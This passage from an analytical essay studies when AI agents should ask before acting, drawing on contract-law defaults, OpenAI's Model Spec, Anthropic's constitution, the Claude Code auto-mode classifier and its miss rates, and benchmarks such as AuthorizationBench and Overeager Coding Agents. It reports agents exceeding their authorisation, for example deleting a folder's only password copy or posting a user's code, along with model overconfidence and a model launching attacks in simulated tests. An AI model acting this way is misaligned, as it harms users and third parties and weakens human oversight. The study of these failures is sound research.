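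These tests used a model as the approver, so they don't show how much such reports would help people. A trial run also can't safely include actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email. In the storage example, the report would help the user only if it gave the files' owners or when someone last opened them.

### Answers that come too late

Experiments by Gulati and colleagues showed that even a correct answer can lose its value during a long task. For example, when a user wanted spreadsheet data in CSV format, agents that learned this after 10% of the expected steps used CSV from the start. Agents that learned it after 90% had already finished the task in the wrong format.

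The decline for goals was steep on the tool-use benchmark described earlier, but it wasn't universal. The next table gives success rates for missing goals on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Never told | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Told from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Software repair | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
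| Office work | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

In software repair, learning the goal helped even when the agent was 90% of the way through the task. In office work, learning it partway through made no clear difference, perhaps because the agents failed most tasks even when they had all the information from the start.

The paper's abstract claims that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. Its own software repair results contradict this, since all four kinds of information still helped when they came 90% of the way through a task. The clearest support for the claim comes from the tool-use benchmark, where success was 0.25 when information about which data to use came at 90% and 0.33 when it never came, a small difference in a sample of 28.

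Gulati and colleagues also tracked when agents chose to ask, in 300 sessions of office work with three models that are now old. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three had been told that important information might be missing.

The answers in these experiments were always correct, so an answer from a distracted person would be worth less. Under the earlier bound, a question can save at most r(1 − C)(1 − p)L, where r is the share of mistakes the user catches and C is the share of the work that the answer comes too late to change. If r and C are both 0.5, the user's threshold falls from 0.90 to at most 0.60.

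Fatigue is another reason to ask about the goal early, when the user has probably seen fewer prompts. But some questions can wait. If the agent plans to delete a folder in the last step of a long task, asking just before that step can still save the whole folder.

### Approval and informed consent

An approval, such as a click on "yes", is informed consent only if the person understood what the agent was about to do and had a real chance to refuse. Anthropic explains that its check makes mistakes when it finds "approval-shaped evidence" in a conversation, such as a request to clean up a proposed code change, and treats it as consent to overwrite the project's history.

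Past approvals are weak evidence of consent. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. The study concludes that repeatedly clicking "allow" doesn't by itself show that a user wants the system to make the same decision for them in future.

A user who approves an action by reflex is arguably still responsible for what happens next. The user chose to use the agent, could have read the prompt, and was the last person able to stop the action. If the agent notes in the prompt that a folder belongs to the finance team and that somebody edited it yesterday, a user who approves its deletion without reading the prompt deserves a good share of the blame.

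The case is much weaker when the prompt is the fifty-first of the day and shows only a command. The operator chose how many prompts to show and what they contain. If it knows that people stop only about one dangerous command in twenty when shown such prompts, it can't reasonably treat the user's click as a safeguard, just as a factory can't rely on an alarm it knows usually fails. It seems fair to hold users responsible roughly to the extent that the prompt gave them a real chance to catch the mistake.

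Operators would also have a bad incentive if every click shifted responsibility to the user. In the storage example at 95% confidence, the operator's expected loss from a wrong deletion is 2.5, and its loss from asking is 1. If a click shifted the whole deletion loss to the user, the operator would gain by asking even if the user never caught a mistake. The agent would ask more questions, people would read them less carefully, and wrong deletions would still destroy the other team's files.

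## Setting the default when nobody has chosen

When neither the user nor the operator has chosen a threshold, the agent follows one that somebody else built in. Courts face a similar problem when the parties to a contract disagree about something it doesn't mention. They apply a default rule, which holds unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

### Default rules in contract law

If the default is the rule that most parties would have chosen, most of them don't have to write it down. For an agent, this would be the threshold that most users want. But Ayres and Gertner (1989) argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* that the majority's rule isn't always the best default. It also matters how much the minority loses under it, and how easily people can arrange something else.

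Suppose an agent has 100 users. A mistake causes a loss of 20 units for 80 of them and 200 units for the other 20, while a question causes a loss of 2 units for any user. The first group wants the agent to act without asking only when it is at least 90% sure, and the second wants a threshold of 99%. When the agent is 95% sure, a default of 90% makes it act for everyone, with a total expected loss of 280 units (80 × 1 + 20 × 10). A default of 99% makes it ask everyone, for a total loss of 200. The minority's threshold is therefore the better default unless those users can easily change the setting.

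Ayres and Gertner also described penalty defaults, which are rules that at least one party would dislike. That party then has a reason to speak up and reveal what it knows. Their best-known example is the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A mill's crankshaft broke, and the owners sent it away by carrier as the pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it late and the mill stood idle, but the court held that the carrier did not owe the lost profits, because it had no reason to expect them. A mill owner who wants more protection therefore has to tell the carrier what is at stake, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. (Eric Posner later argued that contract law contains no real penalty defaults and that these cases have other explanations. An agent's designer could still use one.)

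An agent's operator is usually best placed to know how often the agent makes mistakes. A penalty default for operators might make the agent ask before every consequential action until the operator has disclosed the agent's error rate and chosen a threshold. Operators would have a strong reason to do both, since constant questions make the product worse.

Users know more than operators about what their own files are worth. A penalty default like the rule in *Hadley* would let the agent assume that a folder has ordinary value unless the user says otherwise. That seems fair if users know about the rule. Applying it to another team's folder would be unfair and ineffective, because a team that doesn't know about the conversation would lose protection without a chance to say what the folder is worth.

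### Why defaults stick

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people to imagine they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they had to opt out, 82% stayed donors. Among people who had to choose without a default, 79% agreed, so the opt-in rate understated how many people wanted to donate.

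That was a hypothetical choice, but in *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) found a similar pattern with real money. When a company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, many of them kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had picked. By the same reasoning, an operator that ships an agent with a threshold of 95% may find most users still at 95% a year later, and shouldn't conclude that they like it.

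Unlike a pension plan's default, an agent's default can remind the user that they could change it. If the default is strict, every question does this, and many Claude Code users responded by switching off their permission prompts. A loose default gives no reminder until something goes wrong, and if the harm falls on a colleague, the user may never hear about it. Users are therefore probably less likely to change a loose default than a strict one. A very strict default can also backfire, because an annoyed user may switch off all the questions, including the useful ones.

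### When everyone in the bargain agrees

A default that every user wants can still harm others. Suppose 100 users each face the choice in the storage example, with a threshold of 0.90 and an agent that is 95% sure. If the agent deletes all 100 folders without asking, each user's expected loss falls from 2 to 1, a total reduction of 100 units. The other teams' expected losses total 2,000 units. No user has a reason to change the setting, and an operator that surveyed the users would find them all content.

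Contract lawyers distinguish defaults from immutable rules, which the parties cannot change even by agreement. Ayres and Gertner wrote that an immutable rule may be justified if it protects the parties from their own choices or protects people outside the contract. The second justification applies to the other teams, since it makes little sense to let the user and operator waive a rule that exists to protect those teams.

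### OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions at five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). At the top are root rules, which come only from OpenAI and which nobody can override. Below them are system rules, also from OpenAI, then instructions from developers (roughly what others call operators), then instructions from users, and finally guidelines.

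The Spec's defaults also differ in how easily they can be overridden. A user or developer can override a user-level default only explicitly, but hints from the context can be enough to override a guideline. In the lawyers' terms, both are defaults, while root rules are immutable.

The advice on clarifying questions was a guideline, the weakest level. It amounts to the threshold rule without numbers, since the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. It should first try to find the answer itself, for example by searching files. It can take steps that a request logically requires without pausing, but should confirm anything beyond what the request clearly implies. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean Rochester, New York, and mention the assumption. If someone wants a Valentine's card for their husband,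 it should ask what they have in mind.

OpenAI did not specify whose losses count when an agent makes a wrong assumption. Its two examples of serious mistakes were a financial transaction and a text meant for the user's spouse but sent to an ex. The user is probably the main victim in both.

The section "Control and communicate side effects" was much firmer, because in 2025 it was a root rule. The model had to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and favour methods that caused little disruption to users and non-users. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup or do a trial run. If a user asked it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. If the user's preferences remained unclear, it should choose assumptions that would be acceptable whichever plausible preferences the user turned out to have. This resembles the rule that Li, Lin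 and colleagues tested.

### The October 2026 change

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Some of the new material makes agents more careful about what counts as permission. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed.

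The new version also ranks the section on side effects lower. The section is now "a user-level principle", according to the changelog quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly.

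Opus's view has some merit. Under the 2025 text, the user and the model could already agree on the task's scope, including acceptable side effects, but the model still had to minimize side effects within that scope, whatever the user wanted. Now a user or developer can waive that duty too. A hurried tone isn't enough to waive it, because only an explicit instruction overrides a user-level principle.

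The change matters most when the side effects fall on someone else, as when the user says "I'll take the risk" about a folder that might belong to another team. Under the old ranking, an agent had a root-level reason to look for a gentler method, such as moving the folder to the trash. Under the new one, the user's instruction can override that reason. The other team's protection then depends on the rest of the Spec. For instance, the value of care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

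Under a related root-level rule, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects can be just as real.

Models don't follow the Spec perfectly, whatever the ranking. OpenAI measured compliance at 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, compared with 72% for the much older GPT-4o. Those figures cover all kinds of behaviour, so they don't measure how often a model asks when it should.

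### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's constitution also ranks principals but leaves more to the model's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Claude should treat an operator somewhat like a trusted employer and a user somewhat like a trusted adult member of the public, but trust neither unconditionally. Operators can adjust Claude's defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the operator's limits. Claude should examine requests to loosen its behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

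When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. When it weighs a possible harm, it should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether they have consented. An agent following this advice would notice that the user who says "I'll take the risk" has consented and the other team has not. It would still have to decide how much weight to give the other team's losses, because Anthropic provides no figure.

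According to the constitution, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question and doing other work in the meantime, or making choices that are easy to reverse. It should take special care just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

OpenAI and Anthropic had few outside standards to follow when they wrote these documents. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists.

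### Auto mode as a default

Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, is a more concrete default because it runs outside the agent and can block a command. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become standard.

Auto mode allows tools that only read or search files to run without review, along with certain narrow actions the user has approved in advance. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. A second model, the classifier, reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

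The classifier starts with more than twenty blocking rules, which cover irreversible destruction, data leaks, weakened security and reliance on untrusted sources. One group of rules protects other people more directly, by blocking changes to shared resources and to jobs that the agent didn't create. Applying the rule about jobs requires knowing who started a job but not what it is worth, so nobody has to estimate L.

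Parts of auto mode work like penalty defaults. The classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. A user who wants that has to ask for it specifically. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the agent is working in. A company that wants its agents to use other internal systems has to list them, and it knows better than Anthropic which systems are its own.

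Whoever configures auto mode, such as an administrator or an individual user, can change the list of trusted systems, the block rules and the exceptions to those rules. An administrator can therefore add a rule that protects another team's storage, or an exception that leaves it exposed. The instructions for interpreting an action and the user's consent are the same for everyone.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to do the task. It stops and turns to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

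### What the second stage implies about costs

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and errs towards blocking. The second more carefully reviews only the actions the first flagged, and either confirms each block or lets the action through. It can therefore reduce wrongful blocks but cannot catch anything the first stage missed.

Anthropic measured wrongful blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on the 52 real "overeager" actions mentioned earlier, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. A third test used 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

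| | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents 81 wrongful blocks per 1,000 harmless actions but lets through another 104 of every 1,000 overeager ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common overeager actions are and how much worse a miss is than a wrongful block.

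Let q be the share of reviewed actions that are overeager, b the cost of a wrongful block and L the cost of a miss. The second stage saves 0.081(1 − q)b per action and adds an expected loss of 0.104qL. It is worth using if

L/b < 0.78 × (1 − q)/q

| Share of actions that are overeager | Largest L/b at which the second stage is worth using |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 77 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 778 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,788 |

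We can't estimate q from the 52 actions, because Anthropic selected them for being overeager. But by running the second stage, Anthropic in effect judged that L/b is below the limit for the actual q.

That judgement can depend on whose losses count. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager and a wrongful block causes a loss of half a unit, because the agent usually tries something else. With the fictional losses from the storage example, the user and operator lose 70 units from each missed overeager action, as much as from 140 wrongful blocks, so they would want the second stage. Adding the other team's losses raises the total to 470 units, as much as from 940 wrongful blocks, and the first stage alone would then be better.

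This calculation probably understates the harm of wrongful blocks on long tasks. With the first stage alone, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after an average of about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 with both stages, so the user would have to step in far more often.

The miss rates are also uncertain because the sample is only 52 actions. A rate of 17% is nine actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The whole increase in misses comes from five or six actions. (A rate of 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions, so it may be an average over several runs.)

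### Ask before anything irreversible

A much simpler default would have the agent ask before any action that nobody can undo. An agent can often tell whether an action is reversible even when it doesn't know who owns a file or what the file is worth. This rule would have covered the deletion of PocketOS's database, and it protects both users and strangers.

It would also produce a huge number of questions, because nobody can fully take back an email, a payment or a public post. The rule effectively sets the threshold at 1 for all of these, however little is at stake. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the user doesn't want an old screenshot, and that losing a wanted one would be a loss of 10. Asking then adds a loss of 2 to prevent an expected loss of 0.1. The drop in the testers' catch rate over a session suggests that needless questions also make the important ones less effective.

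A reversible action can also do harm if it isn't reversed in time. In the earlier example, moving another team's folder to the trash had an expected loss of 65 per mistake, mostly because the team might not notice in time. An agent that reschedules someone's medical appointment can change it back, but not after the patient has missed it.

A more sensible default would have the agent use a reversible method where one exists and tell the people affected. The agent would ask only if no reversible method exists and the possible loss is more than trivial. OpenAI's example of archiving emails works this way. The agent still has to estimate L to judge whether a loss is more than trivial, but a rough estimate is enough.

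### Ask before affecting strangers

Users already have a reason to guard against their own losses, so a default could focus on losses to other people. It works better if it covers only damage to things that other people own or rely on, as auto mode's rule about other people's jobs does. Almost anything an agent does affects somebody. An email takes up its reader's time, and booking the last table disappoints the next caller, but hardly anyone would want an agent to ask before doing either.

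The user can't consent for the owner, so the rule should be to ask the owner, or someone entitled to speak for the owner, and otherwise to leave the folder alone or use a reversible method. This is practical within a company, where a message to another team might add a few units of loss. It won't work for the app update, because the agent can't consult ten million customers, and the engineer can't consent for the woman with diabetes. Cases like that need a limit on the risk itself.

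On its own, the rule would also not protect users from large mistakes with their own property. PocketOS lost its own data, and that loss then harmed its customers. If an agent had thought only the user owned the database, then under this rule it would have had no reason to ask.

### Let operators tighten a default but not loosen it

Under the third norm, someone other than the operator sets a minimum threshold, which the operator can raise but not lower. This limit directly addresses the operator's temptation to save its users' time even when that harms strangers, and it protects people who never get a chance to object.

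None of the published norms quite does this. The rule on side effects came close while it was at root level, because no developer could remove it. Claude takes a milder approach, giving extra scrutiny to requests to loosen its behaviour. Auto mode allows changes in both directions.

A single minimum would not suit every case. In the storage example, a minimum set only to protect the other team would be 0.9925. If the agent applied this to the user's own folders too, it would ask even when it was 97% sure, imposing a loss of 2 on the user to avoid an expected loss of 0.6. The user should be free to lower the threshold for those folders. The ban on lowering it makes sense only where somebody else would bear the loss, which is also where Ayres and Gertner's argument for immutable rules applies.

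Raising a threshold doesn't always make people safer, either, because it can produce so many prompts that users stop reading them. Regulators or managers who wanted to enforce the norm would do better to define tightening as reducing the expected harm to outsiders. The operator could then meet the standard by having its agent move items to the trash instead of permanently deleting them, or contact the owner, even if the agent asked the user fewer questions.

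That definition would also help an operator with a good reason to want a lower threshold. If the agent works on copies and the originals are safe elsewhere, a wrong deletion does little harm, and requiring 99.25% confidence would be pointless. The operator could show that outsiders are no worse off and get an exception from whoever set the minimum. For most agents today, the company that sells the model sets the minimum, and it also profits when its agents interrupt people less. An exception that exposes outsiders to more risk should come from someone who also answers to them, as should a cap on harm to third parties.

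## The thresholds that AI agents show in tests

A published rule or default setting describes how an agent should behave when it is unsure, and tests can show whether it does. An agent's implicit threshold is the one a researcher infers from when it acts and when it asks. If an agent usually asks when it is 75% sure and usually acts when it is 85% sure, its implicit threshold is between those two levels.

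An agent's threshold is hard to measure without knowing how sure the agent is. An agent that deletes a folder when it's unclear whether it should may be accepting a large risk, or it may have wrongly estimated the risk as tiny. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated these explanations by telling each model how accurate its predictions were likely to be.

### Implicit thresholds of eight models

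The test cases came from large records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each case included a sentence about accuracy, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to implement it or escalate the case to a person, which is the equivalent of asking.

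For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to the share of cases it escalated at each level of accuracy. The implicit threshold is the accuracy at which that line crosses 50%. The prompts did not mention costs, but the threshold rule gives the cost ratio, L/c, that would justify each threshold. This ratio is 1 divided by the accepted risk of error.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in questions |
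| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no ratio fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no ratio fits |

(The paper is slightly inconsistent here. In another passage it puts both GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B at about 54%, which implies a ratio of 2.2.)

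A coin flip between two possible answers is right half the time, so a model with a threshold of 54% acts on almost anything better than chance. A threshold above 100% means the fitted line predicts that the model will escalate in most cases, even when it is certain to be right.

Neither size nor family predicts the threshold. The larger Qwen model's threshold is 25 points higher than the smaller one's, but GPT-5-nano's is 38 points higher than that of the larger GPT-5-mini. An operator that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and changed no other settings would go from an agent that behaves as if a mistake were eleven times as bad as a question to one that behaves as if it were about twice as bad.

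The implied ratios don't show that the models weighed any losses. They are also less precise at the top of the table, where a rise in the threshold from 91% to 95% changes the ratio from 11 to 20. Some models escalated more often at a higher accuracy than at a lower one, so no single threshold describes their behavior. All eight models are well behind the current frontier.

### Confidence without the accuracy figure

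The researchers then removed the sentence about accuracy. If a model now escalates 30% of cases, the same share as when it was told that its accuracy was 85%, it is acting as if its accuracy were 85%. The researchers can compare that figure with how often the model was right.

Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons. Their inferred estimates of their own accuracy averaged between 76% and 97% across models, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78% only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some toxic comments.

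A model's confidence was largely unrelated to its caution. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, had the highest estimate of its own accuracy but still escalated nearly everything. An operator therefore needs to measure both, because overconfidence lowers the threshold an agent follows in practice.

### Telling a model the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested whether they could move two of the thresholds. They told the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold, and they varied how much the models reasoned before deciding. The table shows how often each model made the choice that this threshold requires.

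| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No costs stated, minimal or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate, but the model then escalated too rarely. The paper calls the combination near-optimal, which seems generous because Qwen still made the wrong choice in a fifth of cases.

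Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked far better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the chance of error by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. At 80% accuracy and a cost ratio of 4, the result is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the model should act. Across the four tasks, the trained model scored 98.3% on hotel bookings with costs stated in dollars and 100% on everything else, including film ratings, which the training had left out.

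When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the trained model's score fell to about 84% on the two tasks they checked. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At cost ratios of 2 and 50, the thresholds are 50% and 98%, so any figure in that range leads to the same choice. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, at the bottom of that range, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training taught the model to apply the threshold rule, but somebody still has to supply the probability and the costs, and an agent looking at a folder in a company's storage has neither.

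### Supplying the probabilities

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) reports a similar result with a small model, Qwen3-8B, and a simple game. One of three boxes contains a prize. The model can pick a box immediately or check boxes first, but each check shrinks the prize. When the model was given the probability that each box held the prize, and could reason about it, it followed the strategy that the researchers had derived as optimal in 94% of games. Without the probabilities, it did so in 23%, which is unsurprising because nobody could play well without them. The 20% it managed with the probabilities but without reasoning is more telling.

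The gains were much smaller on more realistic tasks. In a quiz where looking up documents reduced the model's reward, the researchers asked the model how confident it was and adjusted its stated confidence using its past accuracy. This cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3, but raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293. In a programming task, the model could test its assumptions about a file first or just run its code. Giving it probabilities raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.240. Training it by trial and error without the probabilities raised the reward further, to 0.259, but the model then always tested first, no matter how much testing reduced the reward.

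None of those checks involved interrupting a person. When an agent can ask its user, the source of its uncertainty also matters. A shopping agent may have low confidence because many shirts look alike, or because the user asked for "a shirt" without giving a size. The user can easily supply the size, but may not be much help in telling similar shirts apart. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had models separately report their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request, and made the agent ask when its uncertainty about the request was too high.

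Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked important information. On the household tasks, a combined score for asking when necessary and not asking otherwise was 73% higher on average than with a single confidence figure. The score doesn't weight errors by the loss they cause, so it can't show whether the agents asked at the right level of uncertainty.

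### Judging an action and carrying it out

When a model carries out a task, it may not follow the threshold measured by asking it "Would you act or escalate?" Pochampally had ten models judge proposed actions in 48 scenarios and then carry out the same tasks with tools, one of which let them question the user. Every model asked less often when carrying out the tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

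The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. For example, when the models had tools, nobody showed them a proposed action or mentioned permission. Equivalent wordings of the same question also changed how often models chose to act, by between 4 points (Claude Opus 4.8) and 52 points (GPT-OSS-20B). The thresholds in *Act or Escalate?* come from a direct question, so the same models might well ask less often in real use.

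### Agents that exceed their instructions

Other researchers have watched agents do whole tasks and counted how often the agents did something the user hadn't authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* introduces AuthorizationBench, which has 286 of these tasks, developed from 44 real cases. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent oversteps if it posts the user's code there. The agent can finish every task without overstepping, and it can always ask a simulated user questions.

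The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agent did something unauthorised in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. Agents that finished the task took unauthorised actions about as often (19.1%), and success and unauthorised action were not correlated across the 24 configurations. Extra reasoning made no overall difference to the rate.

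The paper goes too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them, because the tasks come from known failures and include pressures to overstep. On the other hand, the researchers counted only unauthorized actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

Agents that follow the threshold rule should overstep less when a mistake would do more harm. In 91 pairs of tasks, the unauthorised action caused direct harm in one version but not in the other. Agents overstepped 17.9% of the time when the action caused direct harm and 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped clearly less often when there was harm.

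Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevented oversteps, since the tasks where agents asked may have differed in other ways. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed, which real users don't do.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 tests of coding agents on 500 harmless requests. In one request, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of a system's passwords. Three of the four agent products deleted the passwords.

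The framework made more difference than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of tests inside Claude Code, 10.4% inside Gemini CLI, 5.4% inside Codex CLI and 1.1% inside OpenHands. OpenHands stops to ask whether it should continue, while the other three ran with permissive settings. It also finished slightly more of the tasks, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. AuthorizationBench found a much smaller gap, with rates between 18.1% and 19.7% across three frameworks, including OpenHands.

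Clear instructions helped. On 76 pairs of tasks in Claude Code, removing a passage that spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 3.9% to 15.8%, and that of another model, GLM-4.6, from zero to 17.1%. In a broader set of tasks that also varied other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points. (These rates may all be somewhat high. When people rechecked a sample of 50 runs, they disagreed with about a quarter of the oversteps that the automatic scoring had flagged.)

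A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found that agents overstepped in 19.5% of harmless tasks, but it searched for scenarios that would provoke overstepping. Newer models still have trouble telling what they are authorised to do. *DeputyBench* (2026) pairs an authorised version of each office task with an unauthorised one. The best of 11 configurations, GPT-6.2 Astra, handled both versions correctly in 59.8% of pairs, and Gemini 4 Neon did so in 59.3%.

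### Why overstepping is only indirect evidence

Suppose two agents delete a folder that the user wanted to keep. The first has a threshold of 90% and is 95% sure that the user wants the folder gone. The second has a threshold of 50% and is 60% sure. A benchmark that counts oversteps records the same failure for both. But the second agent needs a higher threshold, while the first needs better calibration, because it would delete the folder even with a threshold of 94%.

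An agent may also overstep without considering whether to ask. It may not have noticed that the request had limits, or it may have been sure that the action was useful and not considered whether it had permission. A low rate of overstepping doesn't prove that an agent is cautious either, because an agent that never thinks of deleting the folder won't delete it, whatever its threshold.

To infer a threshold, a researcher has to vary the agent's chance of being right while keeping everything else the same, as *Act or Escalate?* does. Counts of oversteps alone don't reveal the threshold, but they can show that something is wrong. An agent that oversteps as often when its actions do harm as when they don't is either failing to notice the harm or failing to adjust for it.

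### Tests that change who is harmed

*Act or Escalate?* assumes that the person who delegates the task bears the losses from both mistakes and questions. This is odd for its own cases, since wrongly rejecting a loan mostly hurts the applicant. The paper also pools all four tasks in its thresholds, so readers can't tell from them whether models were more careful with loans than with films.

A more suggestive side experiment in the paper asked six models to predict whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. They escalated between 68% and 98% of these cases, even when given an accuracy figure. Qwen3.5-9B has a threshold of 56%, so at the 61% accuracy it achieved here, it would normally escalate fewer than half of its cases, but it escalated 68%. Perhaps the danger to other people made it more cautious. The researchers' explanation is that moral dilemmas have no objectively correct answer,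 which the experiment can't rule out.

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest thing to a test of whether a model's choice depends on who is harmed. A model acting as a manager chooses between a harmful option that meets its business goal and a harmless one that doesn't. In some scenarios the harm falls on people, such as farm workers, and in others only on cheap, replaceable objects. The table shows roughly how often four models gave up the goal to avoid the harm.

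| Model | Harm to people | Harm to objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 15% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 87% |

Claude Sonnet 4 protected people most often, but it was nearly as protective of cheap furniture, so most of its caution had little to do with who or what would be harmed. GPT-4o distinguished much more sharply between people and furniture but still chose to harm people more than half the time. These models are old, and none of them had the option to ask. The test also varies both how bad the harm is and who suffers it. Measuring the third-party weight, w, would require the same loss to fall on the user in one version and on a stranger in the other.

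Other related tests don't show whether an agent's threshold depends on who would be harmed. In part of *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), an agent has to choose whether to follow an approval rule while an absent third party suffers a loss, break the rule openly to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, who will answer too late. Asking can therefore also leave the third party to be harmed. Without deliberation, Llama 3.1 gave an 85% probability to breaking the rule. Deliberation raised the probability of contacting the approver by about seven percentage points, mostly by lowering the probability of breaking the rule. The victim is never the user, so the test can't compare harm to the user with harm to others. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) varies whether the agent or the user is liable for a violation, which changes who gets the blame but not who is hurt. *Alignment Investigation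 of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 often launched attacks in simulated replays of a security test, even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

No published study appears to have measured w directly. The method in *Act or Escalate?* could be adapted to do it. A researcher would tell an agent how likely a folder is to be abandoned and how much work its loss would destroy, and change only whose folder it is. If a mistake costs the user L, the agent's threshold should be 1 − c/L. If the same loss falls only on a stranger, it should be 1 − c/(wL). Combining the two gives:

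w = (1 − threshold for the user's folder) / (1 − threshold for the stranger's folder)

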